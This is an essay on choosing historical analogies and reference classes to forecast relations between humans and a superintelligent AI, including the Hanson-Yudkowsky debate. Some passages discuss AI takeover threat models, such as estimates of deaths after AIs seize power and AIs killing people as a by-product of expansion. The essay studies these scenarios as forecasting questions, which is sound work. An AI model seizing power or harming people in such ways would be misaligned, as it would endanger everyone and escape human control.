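# Choosing historical analogies for relations between humans and superintelligent AI

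## What a reference class is and why AI arguments need one

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas that matter. Nobody has built one, so people who ask how one would treat humans usually reason from a relation they already know, such as conquest, pet-keeping or parenthood. Their choice of relation can determine the answer, as two short arguments show.

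The Aztec argument is based on the Spanish conquest of Mexico. In 1519, a few hundred Spaniards landed there with steel weapons, horses and guns. Within about two years, they and their local allies had taken the Aztec capital, and Spanish rule followed. The argument is that a superintelligence would have a larger advantage over people than the Spaniards had over the Aztecs, so people should expect to lose their lands and their government, and many should expect to lose their lives.

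According to the dog argument, people should expect comfort and care from a superintelligence, because it would exceed them much as they exceed dogs. A family dog's owners know far more and plan far better than it does, and they feed it, house it and pay its veterinary bills.

Both arguments rely on the great superiority of the same future AI, and neither contains an obvious error in reasoning. A person may well find either one persuasive on its own, but after hearing both has to ask what justifies either comparison.

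### The form of an argument by analogy

An analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, is a comparison between two objects, or systems of objects, that highlights respects in which people think them similar. The past or familiar relation from which an analogy argues is the source case. The relation that the arguer wants to predict, here the one between humans and a superintelligence, is the target case. An argument by analogy has three lines:

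1. The source case has features F and outcome O.
2. The target case has features F.
3. So the target case will probably have outcome O.

In the Aztec argument, F is a wide gap in ability between two parties and O is the ruin of the weaker one. The dog argument has the same F, but its O is care for the weaker party. If the premises of both arguments are true, a wide gap can accompany either outcome, so the gap alone predicts neither. A defender of the Aztec argument therefore has to name a further feature that a superintelligence would share with the Spaniards but not with dog owners, and a defender of the dog argument has to name one it would share with dog owners but not with the Spaniards.

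The word "probably" in the last line can express strong or weak support. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that the compound would also dull pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and eventually on people confirmed it. The philosopher Thomas Reid had much weaker evidence in 1785, when he argued that other planets might have inhabitants. He pointed out that they orbit the sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis, and that several have moons. These similarities were real but gave little evidence about whether a planet has what living things need, and Reid claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable". Like Reid, people who argue about life beside a superintelligence cannot yet test their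 conjectures as Schaumann did.

It can also be unclear what a successful analogy establishes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, calling a conclusion plausible may mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that it has passed an initial screening and deserves investigation. Writers easily slip from the weaker meaning to the stronger one. The Aztec case may be reason enough to take the prospect of conquest seriously, but a claim that conquest is 70 per cent likely needs a different kind of support.

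Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements themselves look alike. In analogies for humans and superintelligent AI, the relation between the stronger party and the weaker one has to match. It is therefore no objection to the Aztec argument that an AI has no ships, or to the dog argument that people do not fetch sticks. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, add that the source is typically the more familiar of the two cases, as when a teacher explains an electric circuit by comparing it to plumbing. Familiarity makes a source case easy to reason with and helps explain why dogs and conquistadors come to mind so readily, but it is not evidence that either analogy fits.

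### From one case to a class of cases

When two analogies conflict, an obvious response is to collect more cases. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a new case to help predict its outcome. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. For example, a team estimating how long it will take to design a school curriculum can look up how long earlier teams took to design similar ones. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* calls this method the outside view, or reference class forecasting.

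An argument from the Aztecs alone uses a reference class with one member and a base rate of 100 per cent. So small a class is weak evidence for the same reason that a single coin toss is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that a coin tossed exactly once yields a proportion of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. More tosses usually bring the proportion closer to the coin's actual probability of heads, because everyone agrees on what counts as another toss of the same coin.

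People don't agree on which other cases belong in the same class as the Aztecs or the family dog. Most members of the class "animals that people keep as companions" live fairly well. But if the class is "animals that people keep", it also includes broiler chickens, which far outnumber dogs, and the base rate of good treatment is much lower, even though the facts about each animal are the same.

The definition therefore depends mostly on what counts as "similar enough", which arithmetic cannot settle. Alan Hájek, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry on probability, gives the example of a class of four objects: himself, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest. Half of them are under seven feet tall. He remarks that it would be odd to conclude that his own probability of being under seven feet is one half. The proportion is correct, but the class has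 nothing to do with what makes people tall or short.

### The reference class problem

Choosing between reference classes that all look sensible is harder than rejecting an absurd one. The English logician John Venn illustrated this in the nineteenth century with an imaginary John Smith, a thirty-year-old man with cancer who lives in India. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups and to many others. All three figures can be correct, but nothing in the statistics shows which one to use for Smith.

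Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, uses the term "reference class" in an exact sense. His *Philosophical Foundations of Probability* treats every probability as a relation between two classes of events. "The probability of a six is 1/6" is short for "if one casts a die, a six turns up with probability 1/6". "Cast the die" defines the reference class, A, and "face 6 turns up" defines what he calls the attribute class, B. He writes the relation as P(A, B) = p and reads it as "the probability from A to B is p". On the frequency interpretation, p is the limit that the proportion of sixes approaches as the throws continue. In ordinary speech, people leave out the reference class when the context makes it obvious, as it nearly always does with dice.

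In Reichenbach's notation, the figures 98, 90 and 20 in Smith's case belong to three different relations, so they don't contradict each other, just as Smith's height doesn't contradict his weight. But Smith, his doctor and his insurer still have to act on some figure, and the notation provides no way to choose one.

Reichenbach's rule for choosing a reference class, as Thorn states it, is to rely on the most specific class for which one can make a warranted and reasonably precise judgment of frequency. A narrower class resembles the individual more closely but has fewer members, and a class defined by everything about John Smith would contain only him. Venn had described the same compromise, in which one drops attributes in turn, accepting a looser fit each time, until the class is large enough for its averages to be steady.

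The rule works well when the classes nest, as Londoners nest within the English and the English within humanity, but it fails when they overlap without nesting. In another of Venn's examples, nine out of ten English people suffer from a stay in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from one. Neither class is more specific than the other, so the rule doesn't settle whether an English patient with tuberculosis should go. The right step would be to collect figures for English people with tuberculosis. Venn allowed that a person forced to choose without those figures would go by the tuberculosis figures, because the state of a patient's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. That judgment is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of what causes illness, which neither set of figures contains.

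It is tempting to blame the trouble on the idea that a probability is a proportion within a class, and to hope that another account of probability avoids it. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that this hope fails for versions of all the other main accounts. One can see why by going through them:

- The classical account divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of all possibilities, so someone must first decide how to carve up the possibilities.
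- The logical account measures how far a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and the answer shifts with what goes into the evidence.
- The propensity account speaks of the tendency of a type of physical situation to produce an outcome, and any one situation belongs to many types.

Even the subjectivist account, which seems best placed to avoid the reference class problem, faces it when one asks whether a belief is reasonable. The account treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, and a person can have a degree of belief about John Smith without consulting any table. The rules of probability alone forbid very little, and a person can follow them while being certain of something absurd. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a firmer standard: the best degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools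 that are unwholesome. But the toadstool also has a particular size and grows in a particular wood, and the proportion may differ among small toadstools or those under oaks. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same reply to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. He argues that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain the belief, and that decision leads back to the reference class.

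Hájek thinks that part of the puzzle disappears once people accept that probability is always relative to some condition, much as in Reichenbach's notation. He concedes that people still face the practical question of which of the many relative probabilities should guide their beliefs and decisions. This practical question is the one that matters for anyone trying to predict life alongside a superintelligence.

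### Why the problem is acute for superintelligence

Unlike John Smith's doctor, who has too many tables to choose from, a forecaster of relations between humans and superintelligence has none that fits even roughly. The class that matches the target exactly, "superintelligences that have lived beside humans", is empty. An empty class has no base rate, because calculating one would mean dividing zero by zero. Reichenbach explicitly restricts the axiom that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 to reference classes that have members.

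The forecaster must therefore widen the class, as Venn did, by dropping attributes. For John Smith this does little harm at first, because his street and employer hardly affect how long he will live. For a superintelligence, the forecaster must drop some of the most important attributes. Every available class differs from a superintelligence in some large respect, and that respect varies from class to class. Conquests such as Spain's involve a large gap in power, but both sides are human, with similar minds and bodily needs. Pet-keeping involves a difference in kind, but humans are the stronger side. Parents are more capable than their children only until the children grow up. Corporations and states outlast and outmatch any single person, but they consist of people. Today's AI systems are artificial, as a superintelligence would be, but they lack its overwhelming superiority.

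These classes overlap without one containing another, as in the Madeira example. Conquest is not a kind of pet-keeping, and pet-keeping is not a kind of parenthood, so we cannot rank them by preferring the most specific class. We also cannot collect figures for the overlap, whereas the doctor in Madeira could.

An insurer can tolerate this kind of ambiguity better than a forecaster of superintelligence can. Venn observed that an insurance office could in principle use either table to set premiums for its English clients who had tuberculosis, because it needs its errors to even out only over many clients. Humanity may meet superintelligence only once, so if the chosen class is wrong, there may be no long run of further cases to average out the mistake.

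Forecasters cannot easily avoid comparisons by reasoning only from how AI systems work. The support for a general claim such as "highly capable systems tend to acquire resources" will usually include observations of animals, firms, states or the AI systems built so far. A writer who relies on such a claim has used a reference class without naming it, so readers cannot ask whether a different class would have supported a different claim.

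Venn's remark about the patient's lungs suggests a better approach. He could prefer one table to the other because he knew something about what makes people ill. To choose between the Aztecs and the dog in the same way, we would need to explain why the Spaniards ruined the Aztecs and why owners look after their dogs. We would also need some reason to think that the same causes would, or would not, be at work in a superintelligence.

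## Stating the question without assuming the answer

To find out what caused an outcome, we need to compare cases where it happened with cases where it did not. Several of the usual analogies for superintelligence prevent this because their names describe how a relation ended. For example, someone who asks whether life with a superintelligence will resemble conquest is considering only cases where one side conquered the other.

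### Names for outcomes and names for starting relations

Conquest means that one party takes control of another's territory, resources or government by force or threat. An armed expedition that lands and then leaves without taking control of any of these has not conquered anyone, however large its advantage was. The word can also imply more than military victory. Winter explains in *Conquest* that, for Machiavelli, a successful conqueror also had to lay the foundations of lasting political authority. The sixteenth-century priest Bartolomé de Las Casas condemned Spain's massacres in the Americas and refused to call them conquests, a word Winter links to a legal claim to rule.

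Domestication means that one party manages another's care and reproduction over generations and changes it by doing so. Biologists disagree about the exact definition. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, treats it as a special case of evolution and criticises a rival proposal that looks only at a population's current relationship with humans, objecting that it would count bed bugs as domesticated but not broiler chickens. An observer can apply either definition only after the animals have evolved or come to depend on people.

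Symbiosis is a close association between two kinds of organism, so the term excludes pairs in which one quickly wiped out the other. Replacement is an outcome in which one party takes the place of another.

"Parent and child", by contrast, describes a starting relation. The parent produced the child, and the child depends on the parent at first, but a grown child may support its parents, ignore them or rob them. "Corporation and citizen" likewise describes two parties of very different size and leaves open how one treats the other. Even these names can imply an outcome if someone narrows them, for example by picturing only loving parents.

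The dog argument has the same weakness as the Aztec argument, because the class "pets" contains only animals that people chose to keep. People also met wolves and rats, and often tried to kill them.

### An invented example

Suppose that ships from a technically advanced society reach a less advanced one on ten occasions. All the numbers here are invented.

| How the contact ended | Number of contacts | Did the local society survive? | Did it keep self-government? |
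|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 4 | Yes | No |
| Protectorate | 2 | Yes | No |
| Extinction of the local society | 1 | No | No |
| Trade between independent parties | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Defeat of the newcomers | 1 | Yes | Yes |

A historian who studies "conquests" finds that the local society lost its self-government in all four of her cases. She would have found the same in any set of conquests, because the loss of self-government is part of what she means by the word. A colleague who studies "contacts between unequal societies" finds a loss in seven cases out of ten. His result could have been anything from none to all ten, so it is evidence about what happens when unequal societies meet. An optimist who studied only "trading partnerships between independent societies" would find no losses, but that result would be as uninformative as the first historian's, because the category excludes societies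 that lost their independence.

The 70 per cent still depends on how the colleague classifies protectorates, in which local rulers stay in office while an outside power makes the main decisions. If he counted them as self-government, the figure would fall to 50 per cent. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, points out that disputes about such bias often get stuck on how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. It is better to settle both before counting.

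Choosing cases by their outcome can also produce false explanations. Geddes (1990) gives an example in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in developing countries often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 in a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones. Repression accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory, since a test with more variables might still find a link, but the five success stories had given little reason to believe it.

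The class of historical cases should therefore be defined by conditions known before the outcome. In practice, someone should have been able to tell whether a case belonged to the class on the day the two parties met. This allows "contacts between unequal societies" but rules out "conquests".

A class that passes the test can still mislead if someone chose it because its members had an unusual outcome. Geddes found that among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to be associated with growth. But East Asian economies had grown unusually fast, by an average of 5.2 per cent a year between 1960 and 1982 compared with 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region was close to choosing countries by their growth. "Spanish expeditions against American empires" raises a similar worry, because most people who propose it already know the outcome.

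Starting conditions can also divide a class into more useful parts. Suppose that in four of the ten invented contacts the newcomers needed local food to survive, and that these contacts ended in two trading relationships, one defeat for the newcomers and one protectorate. The rate of loss is then one in four where the newcomers depended on the locals and six in six where they did not. The second rate is 100 per cent, as it is for conquests, but here it is a finding, although from very few cases, because the definition of "newcomers who can feed themselves" does not include loss for the locals.

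### The starting conditions

Anyone who proposes a comparison for superintelligence should state at least five conditions, for the source case and for the target:

- How large is the capability gap, meaning the stronger party's lead in knowledge, technology, speed or planning? Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, shows how much this matters. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only species that counts as far cleverer than its predecessors, the average loss is 50 per cent. He knew of no extinctions caused by other great apes, so spreading the same loss over all eight great ape species lowers the average to about 6 per cent, and spreading it over some 450 primate species lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. The forecaster has to say whether a chimpanzee's lead over a mouse is large enough to count, and to say so without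 looking at which animals died out.
- Who made whom? Neither the Spaniards nor the Aztecs made the other. People would make a superintelligence, or make the systems that make it, and might therefore be able to shape what it wants. Freitas-Groff gives this as a reason why figures from animal extinctions could be too high for AI.
- Who depends on whom? AI systems currently need people to run power stations and build chips. If machines took over that work, the dependence could end or reverse, so the answer needs a date.
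- Do their interests conflict? The condition should describe what each party wants beforehand, such as the same farmland. Calling the stronger party "hostile" because it later attacked brings the outcome back in. Nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would want, so this condition has to be a supposition, for example "if it wants resources that people are using".
- Is there one stronger party, or are there many? Several may restrain each other, or give the weaker party a choice of allies. They may also make its position worse. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from a group that works on AI safety, describes an industrial race in which any AI that protected people would give up a substantial share of resources to its rivals.

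### Survival, welfare, numbers and self-government

"How would a superintelligence treat us?" contains at least four questions about the weaker party: whether any of its members live on (survival), how well they live (welfare), how many there are (numbers), and whether they still decide their own affairs (self-government).

Numbers, welfare and self-government can differ widely, as livestock show. Livestock are numerous because farmers breed so many of them, but they have no self-government, because farmers decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. Their welfare ranges from good to terrible. A well-kept dog has better welfare but no more self-government. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) argues that a lack of self-government would be a serious loss for humans even under a benevolent AI, because an AI that can interfere in people's choices without regard to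 their interests dominates them and so makes them unfree. Someone who cares only about welfare may reject that judgment and still forecast the same outcome.

In the invented example, the local society survives in nine of ten contacts and keeps its self-government in three. Two people could agree about every case and still disagree about whether the record is encouraging or grim.

Forecasts about AI show similar gaps. Freitas-Groff combined several reference classes and got starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For the share of current human resources that AI would control, his range was 5 to 60 per cent. AI control of resources is not quite the same as an end to human self-government, and he allows that such control could in theory increase human potential. But a reader who saw only the extinction range would form a very different picture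 from one who saw only the resource range.

Redwood Research assumes that AIs whose goals badly conflict with their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. It guesses that, on average across the possible outcomes, about half of the people alive would die, and that human extinction has a probability of about 25 per cent. The assumption already includes the loss of self-government, so these figures concern only survival. Redwood Research also counts a person as dead if an AI has changed them, without informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences, even if they are still biologically alive.

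### The time span and the direction of the relation

The same relation can look like a success or a disaster depending on when it is judged. The Tlaxcalans, who had joined Cortés against the Aztecs, were on the winning side in 1521. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with local allies and took control of the whole region. Someone studying "alliances with a stronger newcomer" would count the Tlaxcalan alliance as a good outcome if the study ended in 1521, but as a bad one if it covered a much longer period.

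Geddes found the same problem in a study of Chilean inflation by the economist Albert Hirschman. His figures ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and he argued that rival groups would eventually learn to stop pushing prices up. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she saw no sign that they had learned this.

A forecast should therefore fix its end date in advance. Otherwise, two forecasters could agree about everything that will happen and still give different probabilities because one stops counting sooner. Freitas-Groff's weighted average for extinctions caused by a newly dominant species is 1.6 per cent over ten years, 6.7 per cent over fifty and 8.9 per cent over the species' lifetime. For these figures, he assumes that a superhuman AI would act faster than humans have, and uses estimates of computing speed to work out how much human history corresponds to a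 decade of AI activity. Redwood Research counts an extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover.

The direction of the relation also needs stating. Biologists have asked whether humans domesticated grass or grass domesticated humans, a question that *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* traces to the scholar David Rindos. One can say that people took control of certain grasses, or that those grasses adapted in ways that led people to protect and spread them. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, warns that active phrasing such as "ancient people domesticated mice" biases interpretation because it suggests that people did so intentionally.

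In an analogy with domestication, AI could be either the domesticator or the domesticated. Developers select and retrain AI systems for traits that users like, which makes AI look like the domesticated party. A superintelligence that managed people's food, health and reproduction over generations would be the domesticator. "AI will be like domestication" could therefore mean that people will shape AI to suit themselves or that AI will shape people to suit itself. The parenthood analogy is ambiguous in the same way, since people might be the parents of AI or come to depend on it as children depend on adults.

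### Three claims that an analogy may serve

A writer may use an analogy to show that an outcome is possible, that it is probable, or that the stronger party would want it. Each claim needs different evidence.

One good case can be enough to show that something is possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a post for the research group AI Impacts, uses the conquests of Mexico, Peru and Indian Ocean ports to argue that a small force can occasionally take over large regions with few resources and only a moderate advantage. He adds that this does not prove anything about AI. Choosing cases by their outcome is legitimate for this kind of claim. *Paired comparison and theory development*, an article on choosing cases, makes a related exception to the usual rule against selecting by outcome, saying that researchers often should do so when testing whether some condition is necessary. For example, to test the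 claim that no group can seize an empire without first holding a large share of its resources, a researcher would look at groups that seized empires, and one exception would refute the claim.

Estimating the probability of conquest requires counting the cases where it did not happen as well as those where it did. In the invented example, all four conquests involved a wide capability gap, but only four of the ten wide gaps led to conquest. A forecaster who knows only that the gap will be wide needs the second proportion, which is 40 per cent.

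Geddes shows how much two such proportions can differ in history. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military pressure helped cause nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries whose social structure resembled the one in Skocpol's theory. Of eight serious military defeats there, only one led to a revolution within twenty years. She concedes that the sample was not random and that her measure of foreign threat was crude.

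Part of Kokotajlo's reply to the charge that he picked only successes is that the conquistadors did not have many failures. How often expeditions failed is the right kind of evidence for a claim about probability, but he found his Indian Ocean case by looking for another success like the first two. Estimating a base rate would require a list of expeditions chosen without regard to how they ended.

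What the stronger party would want is also a separate question from how powerful it would be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, covers the two in separate chapters. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* and *Resources for Chapter 6*, Chapter 5 covers what motive an AI would have for wiping people out and whether it might trade with them or leave them alone, and Chapter 6 covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight.

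An outcome is weak evidence that anyone wanted it. Redwood Research thinks that an AI with no wish to harm people could still kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, and that even a very slight wish to keep them alive might prevent this, because sparing them would require it to give up so little. A party can also want an outcome and fail to get it. In the invented example, the newcomers who lost may have wanted to rule as much as the four who succeeded.

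## Deciding whether past cases can supply a base rate

A class of past cases can be well defined and still be useless for a particular forecast. Historians could list contacts between unequal societies without regard to how they ended, then count the outcomes, but the resulting base rate might not apply to a superintelligence. Psychologists have found that base rates give more accurate predictions than careful planning for some everyday forecasts, and writers on AI have argued since 2008 about how widely that finding applies.

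### Where the outside view works

An outside view forecasts a new case from similar past cases, while an inside view forecasts it from its own details and causes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed the distinction with Amos Tversky and later with Dan Lovallo. Kahneman and Lovallo say that the past cases should resemble the new one "in relevant respects" (quoted in Kokotajlo 2021, *Taboo "Outside View"*).

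Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes two of the experiments that gave the method its reputation. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, who only had to name a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so thinking through the details made the forecasts less accurate without helping people finish sooner. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students answered "1 day before deadline".

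The students already knew the figure they needed. They did worse because a plan usually leaves out unexpected interruptions, whereas past finishing dates reflect them.

Yudkowsky compares the students' situation to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The same student faces a similar task and similar distractions each time. He imagines a student who planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If this student now plans to finish 8 days early, "one day early" is a better forecast, and making it doesn't require knowing what goes wrong each time.

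Those three assignments are evidence of when the student finishes. They are also evidence that the student's plans are unreliable, which justifies ignoring an explanation of why this time will be different. A forecaster who tells people to disregard the details of a new case needs both kinds of evidence, and may easily have only the first.

Detailed forecasts are sometimes much better than past frequencies. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two men's blog posts, mostly from late 2008, about how fast an AI could improve itself. In it, Yudkowsky points out that engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch because they could predict each part precisely. He recommends the outside view (forecasting from similar past cases) for tasks that people repeat under similar conditions, where they run into unforeseen problems and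 tend to be too optimistic. He thinks it fails for events with new causes, such as self-improving AI, because people then argue about which cases count as similar. For these events, he thinks the best anyone can do is take a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about the causes and drawing loose conclusions where the support strongly favors one side.

*The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents a good objection to this in an invented dialogue. Plato, one of the speakers, says that people trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have often succeeded. Past cases therefore tell us when to trust detailed reasoning, and we should not trust it where it has no record of success. His opponent answers that people who argue about causes can at least make progress, whereas people who start from different reference classes can only call each other fools. Plato replies that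 those who argue about causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly". He has a point, since a method that makes disputes easier to conduct need not make forecasts more accurate, and nobody has a record of successful predictions about superintelligence by either method.

One reader of the dialogue suggested separating how powerful AI can become, which has no good precedents, from how far one small team will get towards building it, which has many. Most such teams get almost nowhere. A forecaster of relations between humans and a superintelligence can divide the question in the same way. For instance, the forecaster could use the many past cases to estimate how often governments enforce rules against powerful companies. This would be an observed frequency, though it would settle only a small part of the forecast.

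### Failed prophecies and growth rates

In early 2010 a blogger called taw applied the outside view to the "Singularity", which Yudkowsky usually takes to mean an explosive increase in machine intelligence. taw classed belief in the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and claimed that this class was huge and had a success rate of 0 per cent. taw claimed the same rate for beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, and invited readers to find a convincing class in which superhuman AI looked likely, but doubted that they would.

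People have often expected the world to be transformed and been wrong, so anyone who expects it now should ask what makes their reasons better. But taw's reference class consists of beliefs, so it is evidence about how reliable such believers are, and only indirectly about what machines could do. The figure of 0 per cent also depends on what counts as a new world. An Aztec who in 1518 expected strangers to overturn his world would have been right, and so would an English weaver who in 1780 expected machines to do it. Perhaps taw could reply that neither expected the right kind of new world, but then the figure would result partly from which cases were excluded.

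The argument soon became an exchange of examples, all chosen by people who already knew how they had turned out. One participant cited times when people had wrongly expected a break with the past, such as the fears about coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, after which economies kept growing at 2 or 3 per cent a year. Yudkowsky answered with nuclear weapons, powered flight, the moon landing and computers. The reply was that none of these had changed the long-run trends in growth or violence.

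The economist Robin Hanson had already used past cases to make a very different forecast from taw's. In June 2008 he described a history of steady growth with rare jumps to a much faster rate. Yudkowsky gives the figures as follows.

| Growth mode | Start | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
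| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 years now |

Hanson projected from this series that the next mode would have a doubling time of one to two weeks. In the passage that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he says it would be a week to a month.

A rough calculation shows how past growth rates can lead to such a short doubling time. Hunters doubled about 150 times as fast as animal brains had, farmers about 270 times as fast as hunters, and today's economy about 57 times as fast as farmers. If the next growth mode is faster than today's by one of these factors, the doubling time would fall from fifteen years to about five weeks, three weeks or three months, respectively. These times are somewhat longer than Hanson's projection.

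The series has only three ratios, and the quantity that doubles changes from brain size to population to economic output. When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series broke down, Hanson gave a probability of between one quarter and one half that it would not continue roughly as before.

Growth rates alone don't predict how anyone would be treated, but Hanson also used past transitions to argue about whether one party would come to dominate, which matters a great deal for people living alongside AI. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he said that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners and losers. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors than it once did. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly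 go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent.

Hanson also offered a single case, that of the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s Engelbart led a team that built tools to help it build better tools, and showed the public the first computer mouse along with early versions of hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought these were nearly ideal conditions for a small group to gain power by improving itself. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should do so much better. Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting".

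### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky calls this sort of exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's reference class with one of its own. To show how easy this is, he puts self-improving AI in a class with two earlier divides, one between non-life and life and the other between evolved design and human design. In that class, people who predict that things will go on much as before turn out to be far too cautious.

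He adds that the right reference class will be obvious only afterwards. If one AI suddenly shoots ahead of everything else, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up together, they will compare it to the invention of agriculture, and if nothing much happens, they will compare the excitement to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. No outcome would show that a forecaster could have picked the right class in advance.

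Yudkowsky was most annoyed by the suggestion that discussion should stop once someone had found a reference class. Hanson had written that people would offer "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception, and that they prefer inside views partly because these let them show off. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson and taw had based their confidence on experiments about shopping and homework. There is good evidence that excuses like these fail for the students, but no comparable evidence about people who try to work out what a self-improving AI would do, since there had been no such AI to test their predictions against.

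Yudkowsky prefers to reason from causes and accept vague conclusions. In the 2008 debate he illustrates this with Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards more powerful computer chips. Human engineers produced the trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If much faster minds took over the engineering, a forecaster who extended the old trend would be ignoring a change in its cause. Yudkowsky is confident that progress would speed up, but he declines to say by how much. He uses the death of Socrates to distinguish predicting from causes from predicting from past cases. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed others, but a person who knows what it does to nerves and muscles can predict his death without having heard of any poisoning.

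### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought it was unfair to accuse him of ending debate. In a reply under Yudkowsky's 2010 post, he said he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had continued to do so long after the June 2008 post. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually did not try to stop the conversation, but insisted that he had done so in that post.

The more important part of Hanson's reply is about abstractions, the general concepts a forecaster uses to describe a case. He regards inside and outside views as the two ends of a continuum. Outside views use concepts close to the surface, whose value many people have already checked. Inside views use concepts about hidden workings and need longer chains of inference, which leave more room for mistakes. He objected that the main concepts in Yudkowsky's forecast, "intelligence" and "self-improving", had not been shown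 to work. He had made the same complaint in the 2008 debate, saying that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades on many different events, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own concepts.

Hanson does not accept that his comparisons are superficial. He argues that whether a similarity is deep or shallow depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, a hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters to someone choosing a wall decoration but not to someone who wants to know how hard the hammer is to carry.

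Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had chosen these features by imagining how hammers work. He pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is a great nuisance in a toolkit, as anyone can see by imagining trying to pack one. So a forecaster uses knowledge of causes before he starts comparing, even when he believes he is only comparing.

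This seems to me the strongest point on Yudkowsky's side, but it doesn't answer Hanson's criticism of Yudkowsky's own forecast. Growth economists have tested their concepts on human societies, and nobody knows how well those concepts would apply to a very different kind of mind. Yudkowsky's concepts were directly about such minds but had passed far fewer tests. A forecaster has to weigh a well-tested idea used outside its usual range against a more relevant but little-tested one.

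### Do past contacts predict alien contact?

Their exchange about aliens is closer to the question of how a stronger party would treat people. The science fiction writer David Brin had criticised people who want to broadcast messages into space. Hanson comments on Brin in a passage in Foresight Institute's *Alien invasion*, saying that many would-be broadcasters come from a field whose members have long assumed that aliens are peaceful, on the theory that any other kind quickly destroy themselves. He considers this a good example of a "deep theory" doing worse than the nearest track record. He notes that the track record of contact between cultures, species and biomes is "not especially encouraging".

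One commenter objected that an inside view is enough to show that assuming aliens are peaceful is idiotic. Yudkowsky agreed that the conflict was between two inside views, and said Hanson was himself using an inside view to judge between them. He also disputed that Hanson had the only outside view. In the comments on his 2010 post, he observed that most stars do not seem to have been eaten, so one could count stars instead of contacts and conclude that any aliens within radio range are environmentalists. Hanson accepted that this was also an outside statistic, though a weak one, but said past contacts were still the obvious reference class for a future contact.

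Yudkowsky offered a third possibility, that contacts have become more peaceful as the parties became more technologically developed. A forecaster could extend that trend to predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suggested that Hanson had used roughly this reasoning to argue that AIs would trade with people, and asked why it should apply to AIs but not to aliens.

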